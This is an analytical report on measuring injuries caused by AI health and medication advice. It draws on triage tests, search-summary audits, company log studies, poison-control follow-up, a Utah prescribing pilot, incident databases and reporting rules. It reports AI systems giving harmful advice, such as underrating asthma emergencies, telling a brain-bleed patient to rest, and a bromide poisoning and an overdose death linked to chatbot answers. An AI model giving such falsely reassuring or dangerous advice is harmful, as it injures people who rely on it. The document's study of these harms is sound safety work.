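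*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) is the source of a widely repeated claim that OpenAI's health product underrates about half of emergencies. *CARE-Bench* (2026) and *The risks of AI-generated health advice* both cite it. The figure comes from 64 answers, 33 of which advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. But the answers cover only two medical situations, each with many small variations. Worsening asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and a dangerous complication of diabetes for the other five.

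The same researchers tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and found no such errors in 128 answers. Across all six situations, the error rate is 17%. Neither figure is the rate for real emergencies, which depends on how often each kind occurs. Of the answers about problems that people could safely watch at home, 64.8% recommended more care than necessary, but none sent anyone to an emergency department.

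Evidence on poisoning is thinner. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology*, a review, reports that ChatGPT's explanations of poisoning were often indistinguishable from those of clinical toxicologists and were rated highly for readability and relevance. A readable answer can still be dangerous, so those ratings are little help in estimating e. There appears to be no comparable test of advice on handling household or workplace chemicals, even though mixing cleaning products is one of the clearest ways an unsafe instruction could injure someone.

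### AI search summaries

In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions and got an AI Overview for 96.4% of them (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, for which physicians had written scoring criteria. For 2,065 of the overviews, the criteria listed specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews made at least one of them. One example was a recommendation to check a drug's blood levels every two weeks when the drug can become toxic within days.

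The 22.2% is not an estimate of e for ordinary searches. Some of the claims were inaccurate but not dangerous, and mistakes were probably more likely on these questions because physicians could foresee them. The same errors amount to about 13% of all 3,474 overviews that the researchers graded. But the true rate could also be higher, because Draelos and colleagues point out that HealthBench penalizes only the unsafe claims that a physician thought of in advance.

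The overviews handled emergencies much better, giving suitably urgent referrals in 94.9% of the 413 overviews where the researchers checked for them. The cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the statements that the researchers could check against them. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate, so citations were little help in spotting errors.

An earlier audit, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), looked at 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. In 33% of cases, the AI Overview was inconsistent with the Featured Snippet, a web page extract that Google shows alongside it.

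### Tests of models that companies have replaced

| Test | Share of dangerous answers | Systems tested |
|---|---|---|
| Draelos and colleagues | 5–13% unsafe | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3, mostly in late 2024 |
| Kular and Kumar | 19% contradicted guidelines | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 17% of emergency answers not urgent enough | ChatGPT Health, early 2026 |
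| Wu and colleagues | Potential severe harm in 2.9–24.6% of cases | 20 language models and four clinical tools, spring 2026 |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 22.2% where physicians had named an error to avoid | AI Overviews, September 2026 |

Companies have replaced every model in the first two rows and released successors to the leading models in NOHARM. The September audit is the most likely to describe a current product, although Google changes AI Overviews constantly. Some studies are already out of date when they are published. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared drug advice from doctors and a chatbot, was published in October 2025 but tested ChatGPT 3.5 with questions from 2023.

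Newer models are usually safer on average, but not on every question. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, 80 participants tried to provoke bad answers, and the share of inappropriate answers fell from 25.8% with GPT-3.5 to 16% with GPT-4. Of the prompts that GPT-3.5 had handled appropriately, 21.5% got inappropriate answers from later models, though some of those reversals may be due to chance.

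### Why a good model may not help its users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what laypeople do with a chatbot's help. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and to name the conditions they were considering. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used search engines or went straight to trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

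When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users and named relevant conditions more often.

Part of the loss came from what people told the chatbot. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the first message left out information the model needed. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the same kind of brain bleed in very similar messages, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

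The rest of the loss came after the chatbot answered. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct. Participants had no good way to choose among them, so many left out the correct one.

Doctors have a milder version of the same problem. Wu and colleagues gave 101 physicians NOHARM cases, some with access to GPT-5.4. The physicians did better with AI than without it, but they often left out good suggestions from the chatbot and still scored below the leading models alone.

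The control group helps us estimate how many injuries chatbots cause because it shows how people decide without one. More than half of the chatbot users chose the wrong level of care, but the control group did no better. If these scenarios had been real, hundreds of bad decisions would have involved a chatbot, without clear evidence that chatbots increased the total. However, with about 600 answers in each group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points, which would affect many people at the scale of ChatGPT.

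The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and the models date from 2024. Newer ones might ask better questions. Bean and colleagues tried replacing the participants with a language model playing the patient, which would make such trials cheap to repeat, but the simulated patients did better than the human participants and were poor at predicting which scenarios would give people trouble. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of a purpose-built chatbot, but most people asking about a doubled dose will use a general one. Repeating Bean and colleagues' trial with current products would be more useful here than another exam-style test.

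### Accuracy, tone and disclaimers

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain and a feverish child. Five contained wrong advice. On average, 23% of participants thought the wrong advice was accurate, with a range of 11% to 36% across the five conversations. The error they most often believed was attributing a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration.

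Participants tended to rate the chatbot as confident even when it used words like "probably". They were also more willing to follow the two tentatively worded wrong answers (about 3.7 on a seven-point scale) than the three confidently worded ones (2.4 to 2.9). One of the confident answers stated that heartburn is never dangerous, so participants may have found that error easier to spot. The conversations differed in several ways and everyone saw them in the same order, so this study can't isolate the effect of tone.

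Disclaimers had no consistent effect either. The share of participants who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from about half to nearly nine in ten with a disclaimer, and from about four in ten to nearly nine in ten without one. The wording of the disclaimers varied, and researchers rather than clinicians judged which advice was accurate.

People who say they would follow advice also may not follow it. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review, includes one study in which a tool sent people to more urgent care than they needed, and 60% of them intended to go. In another, 53% of patients a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours, though some may have found care elsewhere.

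The best direct evidence on whether people act on dangerous answers comes from clinicians in African primary care. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%). They judged that the clinician had fully adopted the harmful advice in 22% of those cases, partly adopted it in 37% and not acted on it in 42%. Laypeople may follow bad advice more often because they have less knowledge to help them reject it.

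### Errors that injure nobody

A physician who marks an answer as unsafe is judging what could happen to somebody who followed it. Draelos and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that recommends salty broth during an illness, which could harm a week-old baby. The same advice is harmless for most ten-year-olds. Leaving the special danger to babies under three months out of an answer about fever is a serious error on a test, but if one in 20 of the parents who ask has a baby that young, the omission is irrelevant to the other 19.

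Users and other people also catch some errors. Some participants in Bean and colleagues' study steered the conversation away from a chatbot's mistakes. A pharmacist may query an odd request, and a patient told to wait two days may get worse after three hours and go to hospital anyway. A 10% error rate can therefore lead to very few injuries.

None of this shows that injuries are rare. The review of triage tools found no reports of serious adverse events due to AI triage, but the studies were small. In one, researchers individually checked 21 critical assessments and found that none had compromised a patient's safety. By the rule of three, zero out of 21 is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%.

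### Between seven injuries and 36 million

The calculation below covers only questions to ChatGPT about medication safety or looking after injuries at home. Such questions made up about 2% of the Copilot health conversations described earlier, and the calculation assumes the same share for ChatGPT. If each of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users sends one health question a week, Q is about 300 million a year. If OpenAI's "billions" of weekly health messages means two billion, and each is a question, Q is about 2 billion a year.

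| Term | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 300 million | 800 million | 2 billion | OpenAI's figures and Copilot's 2% share |
| e | 2% | 8% | 22% | Major errors about nerve pain; harmful advice to African clinicians; AI Overviews audit |
| a | 11% | 22% | 58% | Smallest share who believed a wrong answer; clinicians who fully adopted harmful advice; those who adopted at least part of it |
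| h | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 14% | Two guesses; upper limit from the 21 assessments |
| **Injuries a year** | **about 7** | **about 14,000** | **about 36 million** | |

The highest value is about five million times the lowest. The middle value isn't a best estimate, because it depends on a guess about h. The high value is hard to believe. Even if only a tenth of those injuries happened in the United States, they would come to 3.6 million a year, three times the number of annual emergency visits for drug poisoning around 2010. Many of the injuries would be too minor for hospital treatment, but doctors would probably still have noticed them.

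The low and high estimates also combine mismatched values of e and h. The low value of e includes only major errors, which should injure a larger share of the people who act on them, yet the low estimate pairs it with the smallest h. Swapping the two extreme values of h raises the low estimate from seven injuries to about 92,000 and cuts the high one from 36 million to about 2,600, making the low estimate 36 times the high one.

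The width of each term's range shows why h matters so much. In orders of magnitude, the widths are 0.82 for Q, 1.04 for e, 0.72 for a and 4.15 for h. All four terms are unlikely to be at their extremes together. If their errors are independent, a fairer width for the whole estimate is the square root of the summed squares:

**√(0.82² + 1.04² + 0.72² + 4.15²) ≈ 4.4 orders of magnitude**

A benchmark that measured e exactly would narrow the range between the lowest and highest estimates only to 4.3 orders of magnitude. Knowing h exactly would narrow it to 1.5, a factor of about 30.

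## What company logs and follow-up calls could measure

Companies that run AI answer engines are best placed to narrow the estimate of h, the share of risky acts that injure someone, because a user who follows a dangerous answer may come back and describe what happened.

### What the logs contain

A company's log can hold the exact question and answer, the time and the model version. ChatGPT users can get this information themselves by exporting their conversations, which come with details of the model.

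A case report can't show how often a chatbot gives other people the same advice, because only the company has their conversations. In the bromide case, OpenAI could have counted how many other people asked what can replace chloride, how many of the answers named bromide, and how many of those people were asking about food.

Later messages could also reveal injuries. A man who is told that his double dose is harmless may write five hours later that he has nearly fainted. The log would then contain the false reassurance, the delay and the outcome. But someone who doesn't write again may feel fine or may be unconscious, so counting these messages would give only a minimum number of injuries.

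The logs also let companies, and only companies, compare people who ask nearly the same question but get different answers, which happens because a chatbot's answers are partly random. In an invented example, 100,000 people ask about the same double dose. Of these, 1,000 get a falsely reassuring answer, and 12 (1.2%) later report fainting. The other 99,000 get a correct answer, and 396 (0.4%) report fainting. If the groups are otherwise alike, about four of the 12 would have fainted anyway, and the wrong answer accounts for the other eight.

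Those eight are 0.8% of the people who got the dangerous answer, which estimates a × h, the share who act on such an answer and get hurt. With only 12 reports, chance alone leaves a range of about 0.2% to 1.7%, but that is far narrower than the guesses in the previous section. This method compares the dangerous answer with a correct AI answer, not with having no AI to ask. It would also exaggerate the harm if people who were correctly told to go to hospital went there and never wrote back.

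### A log study of a mental health chatbot

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Simulations* how a company can audit its own chatbot's conversations. They studied suicide and self-harm, not medicines. Four of the six researchers worked for Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash.

Researchers took a random sample of 20,000 conversations with Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language model checked each one four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Conversations from September were flagged after one positive check, while those from December needed three. Of the 800 flagged conversations, Ash's separate safety classifier had already caught 456. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed 80 real cases. Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of these, and the three where it hadn't all involved self-harm.

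The audit found three failures, but the language model could have missed others, so clinicians also read 600 conversations drawn at random from the full 20,000, without seeing the model's verdicts. They found six real cases. The model had flagged all six, along with five false alarms, and Ash had offered crisis resources every time. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 600 conversations is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.5%, or 100 failures in the full sample. The researchers adjusted for missed cases and estimated three to about 5.5 failures, but this estimate relies on a sensitivity measured on just six cases.

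A study of advice about medicines and chemicals could follow the same steps, with toxicologists as the reviewers. It would have to measure what happened after the chatbot answered, because the Ash audit checked whether the chatbot offered help, not whether anyone was hurt. It would also need to test its model judge on omissions, which made up most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found. A model and a clinician can agree that an answer is incomplete but disagree about what is missing, a problem that *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) examines.

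### Finding one case in 100,000

About 1% of Ash's conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Injuries from AI advice are probably much rarer, which makes them far harder to find.

Suppose one health conversation in 100,000 contains dangerous advice that the user then follows. A classifier has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of these cases, and 99.9% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes over 99.9% of the rest. A second check then looks only at the flagged conversations, with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. **All of these values are invented.**

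| | True cases | False alarms | False alarms per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among 10 million conversations | 100 | | |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | about 10,000 | about 111 |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 86 | about 100 | about 1.2 |

The classifier wrongly flags only one in 1,000 harmless conversations, but there are so many harmless conversations that more than 99% of its flags are false. At ten minutes per conversation, a clinician would need about 1,700 hours to read everything it flags, or about 31 hours to read only what remains after the second check.

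The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A similar language model may wrongly flag the same conversations. If it repeats half of the false alarms, clinicians still have to read about 5,000 of them. A different kind of check, such as comparing the dose in the answer with a drug reference, is less likely to repeat them.

Searching only conversations about medicines and minor injuries, which made up about 2% of Copilot's health conversations, would probably leave most of the classifier's false alarms in place, because harmless questions about medicines look most like the real cases. If all 10,000 false alarms came from such questions, narrowing the search would remove none of them. If all 100 true cases are in that 2%, they would make up one in 2,000 of the conversations searched, but false alarms would fall to about 200 only if the classifier still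 had 99.9% specificity there.

A company could try to skip the clinicians and correct the classifier's count with a formula:

**True rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)**

In the example, the classifier flags 0.1009% of conversations and its actual false-alarm rate is 0.1%, so the formula correctly gives one case in 100,000. If the company had measured the false-alarm rate as 0.09%, the formula would give 12 in 100,000, and if it had measured 0.11%, the result would be below zero. Even measuring the rate to within 0.01 percentage points would require experts to check about 384,000 harmless conversations.

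A much better method is to divide the number of cases clinicians confirm by the share of true cases that pass both checks, which is 85.5% here. If clinicians confirm 86 cases, the estimate is about 100, with a range of roughly 80 to 124 due to chance.

That still requires knowing how many cases the classifier misses. A random sample won't help, because the ten missed cases are spread over nearly 10 million conversations, so clinicians would have to read about a million to expect to find one. Poison centers could ask injured callers to donate their AI conversations. If the classifier flagged 90 out of 100 donated cases, its sensitivity would probably be between 83% and 94%, at least for injuries obvious enough to prompt a call.

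### What companies have published

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, and 0.15% showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

These estimates depend heavily on the classifier. One that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would produce a figure above 0.07% even if no user had psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers. The percentages also describe the state of users, not the quality of the answers they got. OpenAI does publish error rates from tests, but it built those tests around difficult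 cases, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the rates do not represent average traffic.

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that in late 2025, Americans more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital sent ChatGPT over 580,000 health messages a week. A wrong answer may matter more there, since a second opinion is farther away. The company attributes its figures to "anonymized ChatGPT message data" but explains little about how it sorted the messages, so some of the figures are hard to interpret. It also reports that seven in ten health conversations happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. If clinics close at weekends, 73% of the week falls outside those hours, so questions spread evenly across the week would give about the same result.

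Microsoft has explained its methods more fully. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that software removes names, addresses and other identifying details, and a language model then writes a short summary of each conversation. Researchers analyzed only the summaries, although clinical scientists checked the classifier on a separate sample available for human review. This protects users well, but the summaries record a conversation's topic and purpose without the user's own words. A summary such as "The user asked about a painkiller dose" might not show whether the AI's answer was safe or potentially fatal.

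The same paper cites a 2025 Anthropic study of how people use its chatbot, Claude, for support, advice and companionship. That study is also about emotional needs. Google's user figure for AI Overviews isn't limited to health, so it can't be used as the denominator for questions about medicines.

Outsiders can't check any of these figures against a representative set of conversations. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* reports that health made up only about 0.55% of some two million conversations in public chat logs, compared with more than 5% of ChatGPT messages. When Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health had underrated emergencies, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the test did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to Medical Economics. That may well be true, but only OpenAI has the conversations needed to check it.

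### Follow-up at webPOISONCONTROL

In at least some cases, the online poisoning tool webPOISONCONTROL checks what happened after someone used it, which AI answer engines normally don't do.

Its users enter the substance, the amount, the patient's age and weight, any symptoms and the time since the exposure. Toxicologists wrote the rules, which set thresholds by age or weight for each ingredient. According to the National Capital Poison Center, users get one of three recommendations: stay at home, go to an emergency room, or call a poison center. Because the questions are fixed, a parent can't overlook the child's weight.

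People who stay at home get a list of symptoms to expect and another of symptoms that should prompt a call or a hospital visit. webPOISONCONTROL's *Partnership Demo and Whitepaper* describes an automated follow-up in which the tool sends reminders at intervals that depend on how quickly the substance acts. The user picks any new symptoms from a list, and the tool changes its advice if they are worrying. These follow-ups measure false reassurance and let the tool correct it.

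National Capital Poison Center's *Our research* summarizes the tool's first 9,256 cases, in people who had no symptoms and had not tried to harm themselves. The tool's advice was to stay home in 73.3% of cases, go to an emergency department in 2.1% and call a poison center in 24.5%. About 2,100 of the home cases (31.2%) had a completed follow-up. Of those, 82.3% had no effects, and nobody reported a major effect or a death.

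Even with no major effects in 2,100 cases, the true rate could be as high as about one in 700. The other 4,700 or so home cases had no automated follow-up, and parents who had rushed a child to hospital may have been less likely to answer a reminder. The result is reassuring for mild exposures, but with the same response rate, a chatbot company would have no follow-up data on two-thirds of its users.

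*How Well do Online Triage Systems Agree with a Poison Control Call*, a 2026 conference poster by Chary, Reid and Litovitz, compared the tool's triage decisions with a poison center's in 800 cases.

| webPOISONCONTROL's recommendation | Center chose home | Center chose emergency room | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 496 | 3 | 499 |
| Emergency room | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Call a poison center | 235 | 52 | 287 |
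| **Total** | **740** | **60** | **800** |

The tool kept at home only three of the 60 people whom the center sent to hospital. Chary and colleagues judged that the center had been too cautious in two cases and that the third was a non-urgent psychiatric evaluation. They may be right, but Chary's contact address is at the National Capital Poison Center, so an independent reviewer should check those judgments. Even if all three were mistakes, the tool avoided that mistake for the other 57, mostly by passing the decision to a specialist.

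The drawback of this caution is that the tool referred 235 people to a poison center that then kept them at home. A simpler tool, PoisonHelp, referred 662 of the 800 to a poison center and none straight to an emergency room. It kept at home only one person whom the center had sent to hospital, but it left the center's staff to assess most cases. Anyone who scored the two tools only on missed emergencies would prefer PoisonHelp.

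The comparison covers easier cases than a center's usual mix. Chary and colleagues excluded 474 of the 1,274 cases they screened, including cases of self-harm, exposures to several substances and patients already on their way to hospital. Toxicologists at one site entered the data, and they are less likely than a frightened parent to choose the wrong product. The poster compares only decisions, so it can't show whether the people kept at home were all right.

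### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has set stricter conditions for an AI system that prescribes. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI can issue a first prescription for acne without an office visit. Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, describes three stages:

| Stage | Review by physicians |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
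| Up to 500 patients | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Patients have weekly check-ins, and Nolla sends the state monthly reports on the number of patients served and the outcomes observed, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

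The statistical tests are weaker than they seem. If none of 100 patients has a serious event, that is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. With 500 patients, it is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%. Limiting the AI to medicines applied to the skin protects patients more than these tests do. In the last stage, if the AI makes 20 wrong prescriptions in a month and none causes a noticeable side effect, the 10% sample has about a 12% chance of missing all of them.

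Even so, Nolla knows who its patients are, what its AI prescribed and how they were doing a week later, so it can calculate what share of them were injured. General chatbots lack such records. ChatGPT users who ask about acne don't enroll in anything, and nobody is responsible for finding out whether their skin got worse. With billions of health messages a week, physicians couldn't practically review every answer, but they could review a random sample.

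### Privacy, consent and incentives

Health conversations are private, and many users would object to a stranger reading them. Costa-Gomes and colleagues avoided this by not letting people read the raw text. One compromise would be to have software do nearly all of the screening. In the rare-event example, clinicians would read about 186 of 10 million conversations, and the company could remove names and addresses first. The clinicians would still need the patient's age and the exact dose, so the conversations would not be completely anonymous.

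Researchers can also ask users to donate their conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories. A program on each person's device removed identifying details before the upload. The histories included 15,555 health conversations, and a Gemini model rated between 20.6% and 26.3% of them as high-risk, depending on the country.

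Whole histories also include details from a user's earlier conversations that the chatbot could have used. When the Gemini model took these conversations into account, the share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. A test that uses isolated questions would miss, for example, that exercise advice that looks safe for most people could be dangerous for someone who had mentioned a medical condition weeks before.

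The ratings are much less reliable as a measure of harm. No clinician graded the answers, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat the scores only as measures of risk. They also found that the high-risk share rose with each newer model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, although most tests have found newer models safer. This may be because each conversation got the score of its worst message. If people have longer conversations with newer models, more of them will contain at least one bad message.

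Donated conversations are also too few for studying rare injuries. If one health conversation in 100,000 leads to an injury, a sample of 15,555 has only about a 14% chance of including even one injury. The donors were paid crowd workers, and anyone killed by AI advice could not take part. Donations from injured poison center callers would be more useful for studying individual cases, because the center would already know the outcome.

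Linking logs to health records could reveal injuries that users never mention. ChatGPT Health already lets US users connect their medical records, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026). To link the data securely for research, an independent body would replace each person's identity with the same code in the logs and the health records. Researchers would get the code, the dates, a grade for the AI's answer and any later diagnosis, but not the name or the conversation.

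A match would not prove that the advice caused the injury. Americans made 1.2 million emergency visits a year for drug poisoning around 2010. At that rate, we would expect about seven of every 100,000 linked users who asked about medicines to make such a visit within a week, even if every answer was perfect. Researchers would need to compare people who got dangerous answers with people who got safe ones. They would also need separate consent to link the records, and the people who gave it might be unusually careful or unusually ill.

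Incentives are a harder problem than privacy. A company that searches its logs for injuries creates evidence that lawyers can use against it, so it may prefer not to look. If it does look, it can lower its published rate by narrowing the definition of a dangerous answer. Slingshot AI published its three failures, but in a paper that also reported that Ash produced less harmful content than any of its general-purpose rivals.

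Outside auditors could reduce this problem if they had access to the logs and the right to publish. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets out in advance what another company, Legion, must report each month about its AI prescription renewals, including complaints, adverse outcomes and how often physicians agreed with the AI. An auditor of an AI answer engine would need similar rules on which conversations to sample and what counts as dangerous, set before anyone sees the results. In each audit, the auditor should also regrade some of the previous year's conversations to check whether a falling rate comes from safer answers or from more lenient grading.

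## Incident databases, regulators and lawsuits as sources of cases

Company logs are private, so what the public knows about injuries from AI advice comes mostly from news stories and court filings. Two public databases collect such cases. Regulators also take injury reports, but they designed most of their reporting systems for medicines, medical devices or disasters, and these systems often don't cover a wrong answer from a general chatbot.

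### How a case enters the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of events in which AI allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. Anyone can submit an event, and people are encouraged to do so even if they aren't sure it qualifies. Volunteers and staff then apply the rules that *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) set out in October.

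The person submitting a case gives the address and full text of a published source. At least one source has to support the event, the AI's role and the harm. Editors prefer court filings and official investigations, but they accept a social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. A poison center's confidential notes could not support an entry unless somebody published the case.

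Editors also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. This resembles the but-for test, but editors apply it to the source's allegations without investigating the facts. A wrong answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't count as an incident. A near miss counts only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. For example, a case could qualify if a pharmacist stops a customer from following a chatbot's dangerous advice, but usually not if the chatbot corrects itself in time.

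To avoid duplicates, AIID editors search the existing entries by name, place and AI system. They add later articles, lawsuits or official findings about the same event to the existing entry. A separate injury involving the same AI system, a similar cause and a similar harm is a "variant", grouped under the first reported incident. If one wrong answer about a medicine injured 50 people, the AIID might list one incident with 49 variants. Editors can create separate entries when grouping would hide important differences, so the number of incidents depends partly on their judgment.

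### Why the entries don't give a rate

In 2024 the AIID had more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). At least two entries involve medicines or chemicals. One covers the sodium bromide poisoning, and another, *Incident 1370* (2026), covers the overdose death of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old Californian. A full count of such entries would require reading them all, because the risk categories the database applies describe types of risk rather than subjects such as first aid.

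Software classified Nelson's entry as "exposure to toxic content", in the discrimination and toxicity group. A researcher who searched only under misinformation would therefore miss Nelson's death, which his parents blame on wrong advice about drugs.

Entries also appear late. Nelson died on May 31, 2025. The news site SFGATE reported his death on January 5, 2026, and editors created the entry on February 14, more than eight months after he died. A count of 2025 deaths made at the end of that year would have missed his.

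Even a complete and current count of entries would not be a rate. Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts to compare the safety of products without a suitable denominator. They also expect the database to overrepresent prominent companies, spectacular events and stories in English. Dividing the number of entries about ChatGPT by its number of users would not solve this, because the result could change with more press interest or a more active editor. A company's count can also change without a new event, when editors merge or relabel old records.

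### The OECD's automatic monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find cases in news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI models then sort the groups that mention AI into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could) and unrelated news. The public can't yet submit cases, but the OECD is developing a way for them to.

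The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that it will probably misfile later ones as a separate event. A model compares each new event with the ten most similar existing ones, which should catch some duplicates. But injuries from AI advice tend to make news repeatedly over many months. Nelson's death was reported in January 2026, his parents sued in May, and his mother's testimony in Congress was in the news in September. The monitor could easily count these as three incidents.

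The OECD gives two different averages for the monitor's output, about 10 and 30 incidents and hazards a day. That would be roughly 3,700 or 11,000 a year, whereas the AIID had collected about 750 incidents in total by 2024. The monitor's count is probably higher partly because it includes hazards that haven't hurt anyone and partly because it selects entries automatically.

The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including health, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Health's share could fall while the number of health stories stays the same, if other AI stories increase.

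### Counting cases in the press

Researchers can also search the press themselves, which lets them choose their own definitions. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News in English and French for reports of psychiatric harm, screened the first 100 results for each query, and kept 71 of 214 articles. Two people coded every article, and articles about the same event got the same case number. The 71 articles described 36 cases, so counting articles would have nearly doubled the total.

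A study of medicines and chemicals could number its cases as Chung and colleagues did, but it should also report its results by case. Chung and colleagues mostly report theirs by article. Of the 61 articles with complete information on severity, 35 were about a suicide. The paper's summary describes these as 57.4% of "cases", although there were only 36 cases and one death can lead to many articles. For example, if six deaths got six articles each and 30 survivors got 35 articles between them, deaths would make up 51% of the articles but only 17% of the cases.

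The press also favors dramatic cases. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Chung and colleagues' search terms may have added to this skew, since two of their five extra queries contained the word "suicide". A search for medication injuries would need terms for mild outcomes too. Even then, it would rarely find a case like that of a man who faints after a double dose and recovers by morning, because the press seldom reports such cases.

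Press evidence is also weak. Most of the 61 articles relied on chat logs, screenshots or relatives, and only one relied on police or medical records. Just four of the 71 mentioned an alternative explanation.

These articles can't show a trend either. The search went back to November 2022, but every article that qualified was published between September 2025 and January 2026. Newspapers had covered such cases earlier, including a well-known 2024 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, so the first 100 results probably favored recent stories.

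### What regulators would accept

Official reporting systems could avoid the press's taste for drama, but most don't cover this kind of injury. The table gives the main rules.

| System | Does a wrong answer from a general chatbot qualify? | Who must report, and when | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), medicines | Only through the medicine involved | Drug companies, within 15 days if the reaction is serious and unexpected | For decades |
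| FDA, medical devices | Only if the chatbot counts as a device | Manufacturers, usually within 30 days of learning of a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction; hospitals, within 10 working days of a death or serious injury | For decades |
| UK Yellow Card | Through the medicine, or if the chatbot counts as a device | Nobody among patients and clinicians; companies have separate duties | Since 1964 |
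| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually not | Providers, within 15 days of learning of serious harm, or 10 days for a death | Originally due August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Possibly, after a death or serious harm to health | Model providers, "without undue delay" | Since August 2, 2025 |
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Almost never | Developers of the largest models, within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Since January 1, 2026 |
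| New York's RAISE Act | Almost never | Large developers, within 72 hours | Due January 1, 2027 |

The FDA's drug reporting system accepts reports of accidental or intentional overdoses and of harm from stopping a medicine. Anyone can file a report, so a doctor could describe a patient who took too much of a painkiller on a chatbot's advice. The report would be about the painkiller, and the chatbot would appear only if the doctor mentioned it in the description. As with other drug reactions, most cases would never reach the FDA.

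Under the medical device rules, a chatbot's maker has no duty to report an injury, however serious, unless the chatbot is a medical device. That depends mainly on what the maker intends it for. A disclaimer like the one in OpenAI's terms normally keeps a general chatbot outside the definition. A regulator could also consider how a company promotes a product, so an app sold as a way to diagnose a rash would be more likely to count as a device than a general chatbot that answers questions about rashes.

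Britain's Yellow Card scheme makes the same distinction. Patients can report suspected reactions to medicines, including those that follow a medication error, and problems with medical devices, including software. Someone harmed by a medicine after wrong AI advice could report the reaction, but someone who mixed cleaning products on AI advice would have no medicine or device to report.

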